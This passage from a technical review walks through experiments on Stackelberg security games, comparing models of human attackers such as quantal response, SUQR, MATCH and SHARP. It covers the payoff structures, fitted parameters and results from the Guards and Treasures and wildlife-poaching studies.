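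Three of the seven payoff structures came from Pita and colleagues. To choose the other four, Yang and colleagues generated 1,000 payoff structures at random and sorted them into four clusters by features such as the ratio of the attacker's rewards to his penalties. They discarded those in which the competing plans were too similar, which left about 250, and took one near the center of each cluster. The three older payoff structures all belonged to a single cluster, so the earlier tests had covered only a narrow range of games. The new selection was broader, but it favored games in which the choice of model matters, so the differences between plans would probably be smaller in a typical game.

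Eighty people then each played 35 games, five plans for each payoff structure, to provide data for fitting the models. For quantal response, maximum likelihood gave λ = 0.55, so each extra point of expected utility multiplied the odds of a gate being attacked by about 1.7. The data from Pita and colleagues' experiment had given λ = 0.76. For QRRU, the fit was λᵤ = 0.6 and λₛ = 0.77, so attackers treated the least guarded gate as if it were worth about 1.3 extra points.

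Prospect theory predicts a single gate with certainty, so one choice of another gate would reduce its likelihood to zero. Instead of maximizing likelihood, Yang and colleagues tried 320,000 combinations of parameters and kept the one that most often predicted the chosen gate, which was α = 1, β = 0.6, θ = 2.2 and γ = 0.6. These values reduce the effect of large losses compared with the standard ones. The gate with a reward of 8 and a penalty of −3 now has a prospect of about +1.0.

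New players then took part in the main test, which had 70 games, with ten plans for each of the seven payoff structures. Yang and colleagues report 80 to 91 players per game. Each person played 40 games in random order and learned the results only at the end.

### Which plans protected the defender best

The table shows the defender's average expected utility against the people who played, calculated from the payoffs, coverage probabilities and choices that Yang and colleagues published. BRPT and RPT use their standard parameters, and BRQR uses λ = 0.55. The last column lists the other plans that BRQR did not beat at the 10% significance level.

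| Payoff structure | DOBSS | Maximin | COBRA | BRPT | RPT | BRQR | Not clearly beaten by BRQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | −1.6 | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0.1 | none |
| 1.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.1 | −0.9 | −0.2 | 1.4 | none |
| 1.3 | −0.7 | −1.2 | 0.1 | −0.8 | −0.4 | 0.1 | COBRA, RPT |
| 1.4 | −2.1 | −1.2 | −1.1 | −1.9 | −0.4 | −0.5 | RPT |
| 1.5 | −1.3 | −1.3 | −0.8 | −2.1 | −0.7 | −0.5 | COBRA, RPT |
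| 1.6 | −1.0 | −1.4 | −1.1 | −1.0 | −1.1 | −0.7 | DOBSS, BRPT with fitted parameters |
| 1.7 | −1.9 | −1.8 | −1.3 | −1.9 | −1.3 | −1.0 | none |

BRQR was the best plan overall. It was compared with seven other plans, including the versions of BRPT and RPT with fitted parameters, in each of seven payoff structures. It did significantly better in 42 of the 49 comparisons at the 10% level, and in 33 of those at the 1% level. Setting λ to 0.76 gave similar results, so the defender did not need a precise estimate of λ. Payoff structure 1.6 may have had fewer players than the others. Its published percentages are all multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests 60 players, and a smaller sample would make a real difference harder to detect.

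BRPT, which replaced expected utility with prospects but still assumed an attacker who never errs, did not consistently improve on DOBSS. Adding a margin for error to the same theory helped in six of the seven payoff structures, often by a lot, so most of the benefit came from allowing for mistakes at all. The experiment does not show that expected utility describes people's preferences better than prospect theory does, because Yang and colleagues did not test a plan that assumed attackers choose noisily among prospects.

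Payoff structure 1.1 shows how DOBSS went wrong. The DOBSS plan made all eight gates worth about 1.65 points to the attacker. The tie rule in DOBSS assumed he would open gate 6, where the defender gained 2.7 on average, but only 23% of players did so. The largest group, 36%, opened gate 8, which was guarded only 7% of the time and where the defender lost 4.0.

Ordinary quantal response also fits this result poorly. For eight gates of nearly equal value, the logit formula predicts that players will choose each about 12.5% of the time. QRRU with its fitted parameters predicts about 24% for gate 8, which is closer but still too low. Players seem to have been drawn to low coverage itself.

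Yang and colleagues tested this idea in four further payoff structures, which they chose because the QRRU plan differed sharply from the two BRQR plans. In two of them, the BRQR plans put the least protection on a gate where an attack would badly hurt the defender. Between 10% and 17% of players opened that gate under the BRQR plans. Nobody opened it under the QRRU plan, which guarded it more heavily, and the defender did significantly better under that plan. In the other two payoff structures, the least guarded gate mattered little to the defender, and the three plans did about equally well.

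### Predicting the spread and predicting the favorite

Yang and colleagues also tested how well each model predicted the players' choices. The table gives two of their measures for the 70 games. The models' parameters had been fitted to other players' choices, but the payoff structures were the same seven.

| Model | Players who did not choose the model's most likely gate | Distance from the actual spread of choices |
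|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality (DOBSS) | 67% | 0.76 |
| Prospect theory, standard or fitted | 71% | 0.81 |
| Quantal response, λ = 0.55 | 67% | 0.22 |
| Quantal response, λ = 0.76 | 67% | 0.23 |
| QRRU | 65% | 0.21 |

On the first measure, quantal response cannot do better than perfect rationality, because the logit formula always gives the highest probability to the gate with the highest expected utility, which is the gate a perfectly rational attacker would open. Both models were right about a third of the time, compared with one time in eight for a random guess. Prospect theory did slightly worse, even after fitting.

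The second measure is the *Euclidean distance* between the predicted and actual shares:

√(Σᵢ (predicted share of gate i − actual share of gate i)²)

Here quantal response looks far better, but much of the gap comes from the measure. A deterministic model assigns 100% probability to one gate and 0% to the other seven. If it correctly picks the most popular gate, but only 33% of players open that gate and the rest divide evenly among the others, the model is off by 67 percentage points at that gate and by almost 10 at each of the others, which gives a distance of 0.72. No deterministic model could do better when the most popular gate attracts only a third of the players.

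A useful baseline is a model that gives every gate an equal 12.5% chance. Its average distance over the 70 games, calculated from the published choices, is about 0.34, less than half that of perfect rationality. A fair estimate of quantal response's contribution is therefore the improvement from 0.34 to 0.22, which is much smaller than the drop from 0.76. A third measure, on which lower is better, is based on the probability that each model gave to the gate a player actually chose. Quantal response scored between 0.79 and 0.81 on this measure, and perfect rationality scored 0.81.

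A defender still needs to know how attackers' choices are spread across the gates, because her average utility depends on how many attack each one, including unpopular gates where an attack would be disastrous. A model that correctly predicts only the most popular gate can lead her to leave those gates unguarded.

### Why a hard cut-off fails

COBRA and RPT allow for errors, yet BRQR usually beat them. Gate 6 in payoff structure 1.2 shows one reason. The reward for attacking it was only 1 point and the penalty for being caught was 10. COBRA left the gate unguarded, so an attacker who chose it was certain to gain the point. The two RPT plans guarded it only 3% and 7% of the time, so the point was nearly certain under those plans too.

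Against COBRA's plan, a player's best choice was gate 2, which was worth 3.2 points on average but had a 53% chance of being guarded. After its adjustment for anchoring, COBRA valued gate 6 at about 3 points less than gate 2, just outside its margin of 2.9, so it treated an attack there as impossible. But 14% of players opened gate 6, and the defender lost 6 points each time, which lowered her average for the whole game by almost 0.9. Against the RPT plans, about 8% and 9% of players opened it.

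A hard cut-off guards against an error just inside the margin but ignores one that is slightly larger. In the logit formula, the probability of an error falls gradually as the error grows. With λ = 0.55, the formula predicts that gate 6 would draw about 11% of attacks under COBRA's plan, close to the observed share. BRQR's plan guarded that gate 19% of the time, and only 6% of players chose it. Yang and colleagues point to similar gates in payoff structures 1.1 and 1.4. Overall, 35% of players chose a gate outside COBRA's margin.

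The players who chose gate 6 may have been partly avoiding risk rather than making a mistake. With the standard parameters of prospect theory, the sure point at gate 6 has a prospect of 1.0 against COBRA's plan, second only to the risky gate 2 at 1.6. Kahneman and Tversky's certainty effect also favors gate 6. Quantal response predicts the share of players who chose it roughly correctly, but treats any dislike of risk as noise. That is good enough for planning in this game, but it could mislead a defender in a game where the safe choice and the best choice are further apart.

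### Small stakes and no feedback

Players in Guards and Treasures received 50 cents for taking part and 1 cent per point. In the main test they earned an average bonus of $1.45 and took about 28 minutes. Choosing a gate worth 2 points less than the best one cost a player 2 cents, which is little reason to calculate eight expected utilities. Much of the noise may come from players sensibly skipping the calculation, and a real attacker who risks prison would presumably think harder.

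The two estimates of λ give a rough check on this. A point was worth 15 cents to Pita and colleagues' players and 1 cent to Yang and colleagues'. If people responded to money as the logit formula implies, λ per point should have been 15 times as high in the first group. It was only about 1.4 times as high, at 0.76 compared with 0.55. The players seem to have responded mostly to the points on the screen, but the two groups differed in other ways, and 15 cents is still a small stake.

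Much of the original evidence for prospect theory came from students and university staff who imagined large sums. One question in the 1979 paper offered a 50% chance of 1,000 Israeli pounds, when a typical family earned about 3,000 a month. Loss aversion may be weaker when the worst possible outcome is losing ten cents.

Yang and colleagues deliberately gave players no feedback between games, because learning from one game to the next would have made the order of the games matter. The results therefore show how people choose before they learn from experience, which fits a terrorist who plans a single attack better than a smuggler who tries every week and notices what works. Players also knew the exact coverage and had to attack, while real attackers have to watch the guards to estimate coverage and may give up.

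Pita, Yang and colleagues (2011), in *Toward Addressing Human Behavior with Observational Uncertainty in Security Games*, made the information more realistic by showing players only five earlier guard placements. They added anchoring to BRQR and concluded that it was still potentially better than COBRA.

Paid volunteers also may not resemble attackers. Yang (2014), in *Human Adversaries in Security Games*, cites studies which found that terrorists are psychologically normal and plan carefully, but argues that terrorists also have limited information and conflicting aims. Yang thinks the experimental results may apply more directly to offenders such as fare evaders on trains or villagers who hunt illegally, since they are closer to the general population. Experiments could recruit people who match a particular kind of criminal, but Yang acknowledges that such people would be hard to find.

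## Robust planning without a model, and the subjective-utility reply, 2012–2013

BRQR, the plan built on quantal response, had beaten its rivals in most of the payoff structures that Yang and colleagues tried, but they had tried only a few. The plan also depended on an estimate of λ, and police who have seen few or no attacks have little data to estimate it from. In *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, Pita, John and colleagues (2012) therefore looked for a way to limit the damage from attackers' errors without predicting them. Their algorithm, MATCH, did better than BRQR in a much larger set of games, which raised the question of whether defenders should model attackers at all.

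### MATCH: a loss in proportion to the error

MATCH starts from the attacker's best target, as DOBSS does, and then limits how much worse off the defender can be if he picks another one. If an error costs the attacker 2 points, it may cost the defender at most β × 2 points, where β is a number she chooses in advance. Let k be the attacker's best target. For every other target i that still has some chance of being unguarded, the plan must satisfy

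Uₖᵈ − Uᵢᵈ ≤ β(Uₖᵃ − Uᵢᵃ)

Among the plans that meet this condition, MATCH picks the one that gives the defender the most when the attacker goes to k.

In the two-target game, an attacker who goes to B instead of A gives up (6 − 8x) − (4x − 2), or 8 − 12x. The same error costs the defender −6(1 − x) + 9x, or 15x − 6. With β = 1, the condition is therefore

15x − 6 ≤ 8 − 12x

which means that x can be at most 14/27, or about 0.52. The defender wants as much coverage at A as the condition allows, so she sets x = 0.52. Her utility is −2.89 if the attacker chooses A and −4.67 if he chooses B. The error costs each of them 1.78 points.

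| β | Chance x that the guard is at A | Defender's utility, attack at A | Defender's utility, attack at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | −3.60 | −3.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | −3.14 | −4.29 |
| 1 | 0.52 | −2.89 | −4.67 |
| 2 | 0.56 | −2.62 | −5.08 |
| 5 | 0.61 | −2.32 | −5.52 |
| very large | toward 0.67 | toward −2 | toward −6 |

The first row is the maximin plan and the last is the strong Stackelberg equilibrium. Pita (2012) proved in *The Human Element* that both limits hold in every security game of this kind. Between these limits, β sets how much the defender will give up against a perfectly rational attacker for protection against a careless one. Unlike COBRA, MATCH has no cut-off beyond which it ignores errors. The defender may lose more when the attacker makes a larger error, but only in proportion to the error.

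Against the logit attackers of the earlier example, the robust β = 1 plan loses much utility only if the attacker is quite accurate. When λ is 0.5, it gets −3.41, compared with −3.40 for the best plan. When λ is 5, it gets −2.89, while a defender who knew λ could get −2.44.

MATCH still relies on assumptions about the attacker, because it requires his payoffs and measures the size of his errors in expected utility. The effect of a given β also depends on how the analyst scales the two players' payoffs. If the analyst doubled all the attacker's payoffs, β = 1 would allow the defender to lose twice as much from the same error. In the experiments both players' payoffs ran from −10 to 10, which made β = 1 a natural choice, but a real defender would have to decide how many of the attacker's points are worth one of hers.

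### MATCH against BRQR in a hundred games

Pita and colleagues compared MATCH with BRQR in the Guards and Treasures game, starting with four of Yang and colleagues' payoff structures. The two methods produced similar plans for these structures, with coverage of each gate differing by at most 12.6 percentage points. MATCH still did significantly better in two of the four, and there was no significant difference in the other two.

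For a broader test, Pita and colleagues generated 1,000 new payoff structures in which the two players' payoffs ranged from unrelated to strongly opposed. They picked 100 that covered the range from nearly identical plans to very different ones. Online workers in the United States played these games and learned the result after each one. They earned $1.50 plus 15 cents per point in a small sample of their games. As a check, every player also faced two games with an obvious best gate. Pita's thesis reports that 27 of the 280 recruits failed this check and their choices were excluded.

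With β = 1 and λ = 0.75, MATCH was significantly better in 42 of the 100 payoff structures, BRQR was significantly better in 6, and neither had a significant advantage in the other 52. If the plans were equally good everywhere, about 5 of 100 comparisons would reach significance by chance, so chance cannot explain the 42 to 6 result. MATCH was also much faster to compute, because standard solvers can handle its linear constraints.

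Pita and colleagues then ran a chi-squared test in each of the 100 payoff structures to check whether players' choices differed from quantal response's predictions by more than chance would explain. The test rejected quantal response in 83 of them, and 40 of MATCH's 42 wins came from those 83. In the other 17, where the model's predictions were at least plausible, MATCH won twice, BRQR won three times, and there were 12 draws. Pita and colleagues concluded that even a decent model may not be good enough for security. But five clear results in 17 games are too few to establish that, and the pattern also fits a simpler explanation, that BRQR lost because its model was wrong.

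BRQR might have lost to MATCH because of a poor estimate of λ. To test this, Pita and colleagues took 15 of the payoff structures in which MATCH had won, fitted a separate λ to each, and recruited 41 new players. The fitted values ranged from 0.01, which is almost random choice, to 1.39, so a λ from one game was a poor guide to another. MATCH was still significantly better in eight of the 15 games, and neither plan was significantly better in the other seven. BRQR's improvement is hard to interpret, because games chosen for a lopsided result tend to be less lopsided the second time. The more damaging finding was that a chi-squared test rejected quantal response in all 15 games even with λ fitted to each, so adjusting λ alone would not have fixed the model.

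Jiang, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Monotonic Maximin*, made the related objection that most plans built on a behavioral model come with no guarantee of quality. By early 2013 the case for modeling attackers looked weak. Nguyen, Pita and colleagues (2013), in *Modeling Human Adversary Decision Making in Security Games*, asked whether modeling attackers had any value. They suggested that the fault lay in the use of expected utility, and that people might still choose noisily among targets but judge each one by some other measure.

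### SUQR: a weighted sum in place of expected utility

The new measure came from Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*. Their model, *subjective utility quantal response* (SUQR), keeps the logit formula but replaces expected utility with a weighted sum of three numbers on the player's screen:

Ûᵢ = w₁xᵢ + w₂Rᵢᵃ + w₃Pᵢᵃ

qᵢ = e^(Ûᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(Ûⱼ)

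There is no separate λ, because doubling it would have the same effect as doubling all three weights. Large weights therefore mean less noise.

To learn the weights, Nguyen and colleagues used the choices of 33 people in 10 games, made up of five payoff structures with a MATCH plan and a BRQR plan for each. If Nᵢ people attack target i under a given plan, out of N in all, the log of the likelihood is

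Σᵢ NᵢÛᵢ − N log Σᵢ e^(Ûᵢ)

The first term is linear in the weights, and the second subtracts a convex function of them. The whole expression is therefore concave and has a single peak, which an ordinary solver can find.

The first weights were −9.85 for coverage, 0.37 for the reward and 0.15 for the penalty. An extra 0.1 of coverage lowers a gate's score by 0.985, which cuts its odds of being attacked by almost two thirds. To offset that, the reward would have to rise by about 2.7 points (0.985/0.37) or the penalty shrink by about 6.6, so players seem to have given the penalty much less attention than the reward.

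Expected utility has no fixed exchange rate between coverage and reward. Offsetting a rise in a gate's coverage from 0.375 to 0.475 takes nearly 4 more points of reward if the gate's payoffs are 10 and −10, but less than half a point if they are 1 and −1. SUQR makes some odd predictions because, unlike expected utility, it does not multiply each payoff by the chance of getting it. For example, if two gates are never guarded and offer the same reward, but one has a penalty of −1 and the other −10, SUQR predicts nearly four times as many attacks on the first, even though neither penalty can occur.

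Nguyen and colleagues call the weighted sum unconventional and suggest that it works because people use simple rules of thumb. Comparing eight gates by expected utility takes sixteen multiplications. It is easier to scan three columns of numbers and favor gates that look good in all of them. They also cite older psychology research that found that simple sums of features often predict well, while more complex models may fit noise in the data.

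A weighted sum is also close to expected utility for gates near the middle of the range. When three guards protect eight gates, average coverage is 0.375. Near a gate with that coverage, a reward of 5.5 and a penalty of −5.5, quantal response with λ = 0.77, the value Nguyen and colleagues later estimated for online workers, behaves like SUQR with weights of about −8.5 on coverage, 0.48 on reward and 0.29 on penalty. The SUQR weights that Nguyen and colleagues found give more importance to coverage and less to both payoffs. This matches Yang and colleagues' experiment, in which lightly guarded gates drew more attacks than expected utility could explain.

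The difference can matter greatly to a defender. If SUQR's first weights applied in the two-target game, 86% of attackers would choose B under the equilibrium plan of x = 2/3, and the defender's utility would be −5.43, compared with −4 against a plain logit attacker. Her best plan against SUQR attackers would be x = 0.49, with a utility of −3.27. These numbers are only an illustration, because the weights come from games with eight gates.

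### How well SUQR predicted choices

Nguyen and colleagues ran the same kind of chi-squared test on the 100 payoff structures from the MATCH experiment. The test did not reject SUQR in 51% of them, compared with 8% for plain quantal response. Adding the defender's reward and penalty to SUQR did not help, as that version was not rejected in 44%. Each game had only 25 to 42 players spread over eight gates, too few for the test to detect moderate errors. Since SUQR passed only about half the games on such a weak test, a better model could still improve on it considerably.

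The comparison also favored SUQR, because its weights came from the MATCH experiment, while quantal response used a λ of 0.76 from an older one. The disadvantage was probably small, since a later fit to online workers gave 0.77. It is more puzzling that Pita and colleagues, with almost the same λ, had failed to reject quantal response in 17 of the 100 games, while Nguyen and colleagues reported 8. Nguyen and colleagues do not explain the difference, but SUQR did far better than either figure.

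In *Empirical Comparisons of Descriptive Multi-objective Adversary Models in Stackelberg Security Games*, Cui and John (2014) made a fairer comparison by fitting nine models to the same data. They reanalyzed three Guards and Treasures experiments with more than 1,000 players and scored each model on fit, minus a penalty for each extra parameter. The three-part weighted sum beat expected utility in all three experiments. In two of them, the defender's payoffs influenced players about as much as their own, contrary to what Nguyen and colleagues had found.

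When Cui and John fitted the models to each player separately, plain expected utility fit best for only 14 of 1,049 players. No other model fit best for most players, so a single set of weights describes a crowd better than it describes any one attacker. *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games* reports that combining SUQR with prospect theory predicted choices in its game even better.

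### SU-BRQR against MATCH

SU-BRQR is the plan that maximizes the defender's average utility against SUQR attackers, and it is found by the same search as BRQR. Nguyen and colleagues tested it against MATCH in 22 new payoff structures, chosen so that the competing plans would differ. At least 45 online workers played each game, and the same people faced both plans. SU-BRQR did significantly better in 13 of the 22 structures and MATCH in one.

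They also tried to improve MATCH. One version measured the attacker's errors with SUQR's weighted sum instead of expected utility. Another kept expected utility but set β to whichever of 100 values between 0 and 5 did best against simulated SUQR attackers. A third combined the two changes. Each row of the table shows in how many of 22 payoff structures each side was significantly better.

| Players and gates | Rival plan | SU-BRQR better | No clear difference | Rival better |
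|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 gates | MATCH, β = 1 | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Online workers, 8 gates | MATCH with weighted sum | 8 | 12 | 2 |
| Online workers, 8 gates | MATCH with chosen β | 8 | 12 | 2 |
| Online workers, 8 gates | MATCH with both | 5 | 14 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 gates | MATCH, β = 1 | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 gates, new weights | MATCH, β = 1 | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 gates | MATCH, β = 1 | 6 | 13 | 3 |
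| Intelligence experts, 8 gates | DOBSS | 19 | 3 | 0 |

Each change to MATCH used part of SUQR and narrowed the gap with SU-BRQR. The version with the weighted sum beat the original MATCH in 11 payoff structures and lost in three. With both improvements, MATCH was nearly as good as SU-BRQR. So a large part of SU-BRQR's advantage came from knowing what attackers find attractive, which helps a cautious planner too. The results are good evidence for modeling attackers, but weaker evidence for relying entirely on the model's exact probabilities.

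Nguyen and colleagues used the 24-gate games, with nine guards, to test whether the weights would carry over to a larger problem. With the old weights, SU-BRQR still led, but by less. They then fitted new weights to 388 choices from these games and got −15.29, 0.53 and 0.34. With these, SU-BRQR had the higher average in 18 of 22 payoff structures, up from 14, and its significant wins rose to 11. The exchange rate between coverage and reward hardly changed, going from 2.7 to 2.9 points per 0.1 of coverage. But all three weights grew in magnitude, so a defender who moves to a new setting may need new data to learn how noisy the attackers are, as she would with λ.

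These tests also treat each attack as separate. SUQR does not account for past attacks, and *Learning bounded rationality models of the adversary in repeated Stackelberg Security Games* states that ignoring how attackers adapt after a success or failure is extremely harmful to the defender.

### Intelligence experts as attackers

To see whether skilled people would choose differently, Nguyen and colleagues had 27 security intelligence experts play the same 22 payoff structures with eight gates. All were current or former members of what the paper calls the best unit of the Israeli Intelligence Corps.

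The experts played better. When Nguyen and colleagues went back to plain quantal response to measure accuracy, they estimated λ at 0.91 for the experts and 0.77 for the online workers. The experts earned a higher expected utility in 34 of 44 games. Their lead was significant in nine games, and the workers had a significant lead in one. The difference in λ is still modest. If two gates differ by 2 points in expected utility, the formula gives the experts an 86% chance of choosing the better one and the workers an 82% chance.

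The experts' SUQR weights were −11.0, 0.54 and 0.35. These are close to the weights of about −10.0, 0.57 and 0.34 that correspond to quantal response with λ = 0.91 at the mid-range gate described earlier. The experts seem to have traded coverage against reward much as expected utility recommends, and to have been less drawn than the workers to low coverage for its own sake. Their choices were still noisy, but a defender who relied on the workers' bias would have misjudged them.

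SU-BRQR, with weights learned from online workers, did better than DOBSS in all 22 payoff structures, and the difference was significant in 19. DOBSS, which assumes a perfectly rational attacker, therefore did worse even against experts. Some of the gap may be due to its assumption that attackers break ties in the defender's favor, since an expert who breaks a tie the other way has made no error. The estimate of λ is more direct evidence that the experts made errors.

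SU-BRQR's lead of six wins to three over MATCH could easily be due to chance, since nine coin tosses give a split at least that uneven about half the time. SU-BRQR had the higher average in 11 of the 22 payoff structures, compared with 16 when the players were online workers. With only 27 experts playing, many real differences would fail to reach significance. Nguyen and colleagues could not get enough of the experts' time to test a plan built on the experts' own weights, so nobody knows whether such a plan would have restored the lead SU-BRQR had with online workers.

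A sample of 27 from a single elite unit is also weak evidence of how much skilled people differ from one another. Nguyen and colleagues give no margin of error for the λ of 0.91. Choices by the same person are not independent, so the data contain less information than the same number of independent games would. Intelligence work may not resemble planning an attack, and the game did not let the experts use other skills, such as waiting for a better moment or finding a way in that the defender had not listed.

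## Repeated attacks and differing attackers, 2014–2016

The experiments described so far treated each attack as a separate choice by an interchangeable attacker. But poachers and illegal fishermen return week after week, remember where they were caught, and differ in how much risk they will take. Their repeated attacks also give the defender data, since each snare her patrols find shows where someone chose to attack. From 2014, researchers at the University of Southern California tried to learn from such data. They found that a defender strategy based on a model fitted to a first batch of attacks could do far worse than maximin against the next.

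### A spread of weights, or the worst type seen

SUQR used one set of weights on coverage, reward and penalty for everyone. *Adaptive Resource Allocation for Wildlife Protection against Illegal Poachers* (Yang, Ford and colleagues, 2014) fitted separate weights to each of about 760 people who had played 25 to 30 games each in earlier experiments. On choices left out of the fitting, the average log-likelihood rose from −1.68 with shared weights to −1.15 with personal weights. This raised the predicted probability of a typical choice from about 19% to 32%, compared with 12.5% for a random guess among eight gates.

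Each of the three weights varied across people in roughly a bell curve. *Bayesian SUQR* therefore treats an attacker's weights ω = (ω₁, ω₂, ω₃) as a random draw from a normal distribution with density f(ω). The defender chooses the plan x that maximizes her utility averaged over that spread:

max over x of ∫ [Σᵢ Uᵢᵈ(x) qᵢ(ω|x)] f(ω) dω

The distribution is hard to learn because rangers who find a snare usually don't know who set it. Occasionally they catch a poacher who confesses where he set his other snares, which gives them enough data to fit his individual weights. Yang and colleagues estimate the distribution from these few poachers and then adjust it to match where the anonymous snares were found. In simulations with 50 snares and three captures per round, combining the two kinds of data worked better than using either alone, and all three approaches beat maximin. But the simulated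 poachers' weights came from the kind of distribution that the method assumes, so the simulations test the algorithm but not whether real poachers fit that assumption.

Haskell, Kar and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Protection of Fisheries with COmPASS*, doubted that sparse data could support any distribution at all. They were working with the US Coast Guard on illegal fishing in the Gulf of Mexico, where patrols detect only some of the boats. Their *Robust SUQR* estimates a set of weights for each detected boat and prepares for the worst of them:

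max over x of min over ω in Ω̂ of Σᵢ Uᵢᵈ(x) qᵢ(ω|x)

Here Ω̂ contains the most extreme types that the patrols have seen, either over all time or only recently. The method can start from a single observation. It is less cautious than maximin, which also prepares for choices that no observed type would often make.

The two approaches can recommend quite different plans. Suppose half the attackers in the two-target game are logit attackers with λ = 0.5 and half have λ = 5. A defender who averages over the two types covers A with probability 0.59, and gets −3.56 against the noisier type (λ = 0.5) and −2.49 against the more accurate one. A defender who prepares for the worst type considers only the noisier attackers, because they hurt her more. She covers A with probability of about 0.51, and gets −3.40 against the noisier type and −2.97 against the other. Her worst-case payoff is 0.16 higher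 than the first defender's, and her average payoff is 0.16 lower.

In simulations based on real fish data, Robust SUQR beat both maximin and a version of SUQR with fixed weights. The score was the defender's worst-case utility over the attacker types, which favored Robust SUQR because it maximizes nearly the same quantity. Robust SUQR also has to estimate three weights from one attack. If the attacked target stands out on one feature, for example by having the lowest coverage, a larger weight on that feature always fits better, so the estimate ends up at whatever limit the analyst has set.

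### A poaching game played over weeks

Simulated attackers cannot show whether real people behave as a model assumes. In *A Game of Thrones* (2015), Kar, Fang and colleagues had the same people attack five times over several weeks. Players acted as poachers trying to snare a hippopotamus in a park of 25 cells, nine of which had a ranger on any given day. A map showed coverage in colors from green to red, and players could look up the exact coverage, reward and penalty for each cell. The reward was the number of animals in the cell, reduced for distance from the player's starting point.

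Kar and colleagues used four maps with 96 animals each. They concentrated the animals at the center of the first map and at the edges of the second, and scattered them at random on the other two. In the first round, the defender always used maximin because there was no data to learn from. After each round, the researchers refitted their model to the attacks so far, computed a new plan and invited the same players back. Each model had its own group of players, so nobody carried over habits learned against another model's plans.

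Keeping online workers in a study for that long is difficult. Between 42 and 49 people started in each setting, and an average of 38 finished all five rounds. They earned 50 cents per round, a bonus that depended on their results, and $2.50 for completing the series, for an average of $7.60. The 20 settings took 46 weeks of play in total.

### Poachers who seemed to like rangers

Players avoided the most heavily guarded cells and attacked those with moderate to very low coverage, but the first fit of SUQR did not capture this. The weight on coverage was +2.876 on the first map and +1.435 on the second, and the weights on reward were slightly negative. Taken literally, these weights mean that players preferred cells with more ranger coverage and fewer animals.

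Kar and colleagues proved that if the weight on coverage is positive, the defender's best plan is to stop randomizing. In the two-target game, if attackers go where the guard is, the defender should keep the guard in one place. With a weight of 2.876 and everything else equal, a guard who always stands at B would attract 95% of attackers, and the defender would lose only 0.32 on average. But if attackers actually avoid guards, they will all go to A, and she will lose 6. In the park, a fixed plan would leave 16 cells where poachers would always succeed.

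Kar and colleagues suggest that people do not respond linearly to probabilities, although SUQR assumes they do. The patrol plan used in the first round is probably a second, simpler cause. Every first-round player on a map faced the same maximin plan, which puts more rangers where there are more animals. Coverage and reward therefore rose together from cell to cell, and the fit could not easily separate their effects. Cui and John's analysis supports this reading. It covered more than 25,000 games, and each player had faced 25 to 40 of them with many combinations of payoffs and coverage. In all three of their experiments, the weighted-sum models gave coverage the expected negative weight.

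### SHARP's three parts

To fix these problems, Kar and colleagues built SHARP (Stochastic Human behavior model with AttRactiveness and Probability weighting). It keeps the logit formula but changes each cell's score.

The first change is *probability weighting*. SHARP replaces the coverage x with

f(x) = δx^γ / (δx^γ + (1 − x)^γ)

where δ raises or lowers the whole curve and γ sets its shape. Values of γ below 1 give the *inverse S* of prospect theory. Values above 1 give an *S-shaped* curve, in which people underweight small probabilities and overweight large ones. First-round data from one group on the first map gave δ = 1.2 and γ = 1.6, so that 25% coverage counted as 17% and 75% as 87%. With this curve in the model, the weight on coverage turned negative. The researchers also entered the number of animals φ and the distance D as separate terms instead of combining them in the reward,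 which roughly halved the prediction error in their tests.

The second change allows for *attraction to what worked before*. On average, 75% of players who had succeeded in one round attacked a similar cell in the next, compared with 52% of those who had failed. "Similar" means close in coverage, animals, penalty and distance, not close on the map. For each kind of cell, SHARP computes a *vulnerability* from the results of a round:

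V = (successes − failures) / (successes + failures)

The *attractiveness* A is the average of V over the rounds so far. It runs from −1, if every attack failed, to +1, if every attack succeeded.

Learning may not explain all of the large gap between 75% and 52%. Players knew each cell's exact coverage, so they learned nothing new about the odds from whether they found a ranger there. A player who consistently prefers lightly guarded cells will succeed often and choose similar cells again because his preference has not changed, while one who clicks at random will fail more often and repeat himself less. Differences between players could therefore produce part of the gap even if nobody reacted to success. A cleaner test would compare players who attacked the same cell and differed only in whether they happened to find a ranger there.

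The third change is *caution about untested conditions*. After one round, the defender has seen how people respond to one plan and has little idea how they would respond to very different coverage. SHARP therefore multiplies attractiveness by a discount

d = 1 / (N − r)

where N is the total number of rounds and r is the latest round with data. In a game of five rounds, d is 0.25 after the first round, 0.33 after the second, 0.5 after the third and 1 after the fourth. For a kind of cell that players have not yet seen, the model borrows the vulnerabilities of the five most similar kinds that they have seen, giving closer ones more weight.

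The score of a cell is then

(1 − dA)ω₁f(x) + (1 + dA)ω₂φ + (1 + dA)ω₃P + (1 − dA)ω₄D

where P is the poacher's penalty. Past success shrinks the two terms that put poachers off, coverage and distance, and enlarges the other two.

As an example, take a cell with 25% coverage, two animals, a penalty of −1 and a distance of 4, where every attack in the first round succeeded. With δ = 2.2 and γ = 2.4, the coverage counts as 0.136. With weights of −3, 0.9, −0.3 and −0.5, the score without any adjustment is

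−0.41 + 1.80 + 0.30 − 2.00 = −0.31

Since A = 1 and d = 0.25, SHARP multiplies the first and last terms by 0.75 and the middle two by 1.25:

−0.31 + 2.25 + 0.38 − 1.50 = 0.82

Kar and colleagues print these two scores as −0.29 and 0.855, slightly different from the values their formula gives. The adjustment roughly triples the cell's odds of attracting an attack, but would have cut them to a third if every attack there had failed. The penalty's weight is negative, so, oddly, a larger penalty makes a cell more attractive.

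SHARP also pools the results of all players. The evidence behind it is that individuals return to what worked for them, but its formula makes a cell where others succeeded more attractive to everyone. That would make sense for poachers from the same village who talk to one another, but the game in this experiment included no such contact.

### Losses in the second round

The main comparison was between SHARP, maximin, and versions of SUQR, Bayesian SUQR and Robust SUQR with the weighting curve added. On the second map, the defender's average utility in the second round was −0.1 with SHARP, −0.18 with maximin and −5.26 with weighted SUQR. On the first two maps, every behavioral model except SHARP did significantly worse than maximin in that round.

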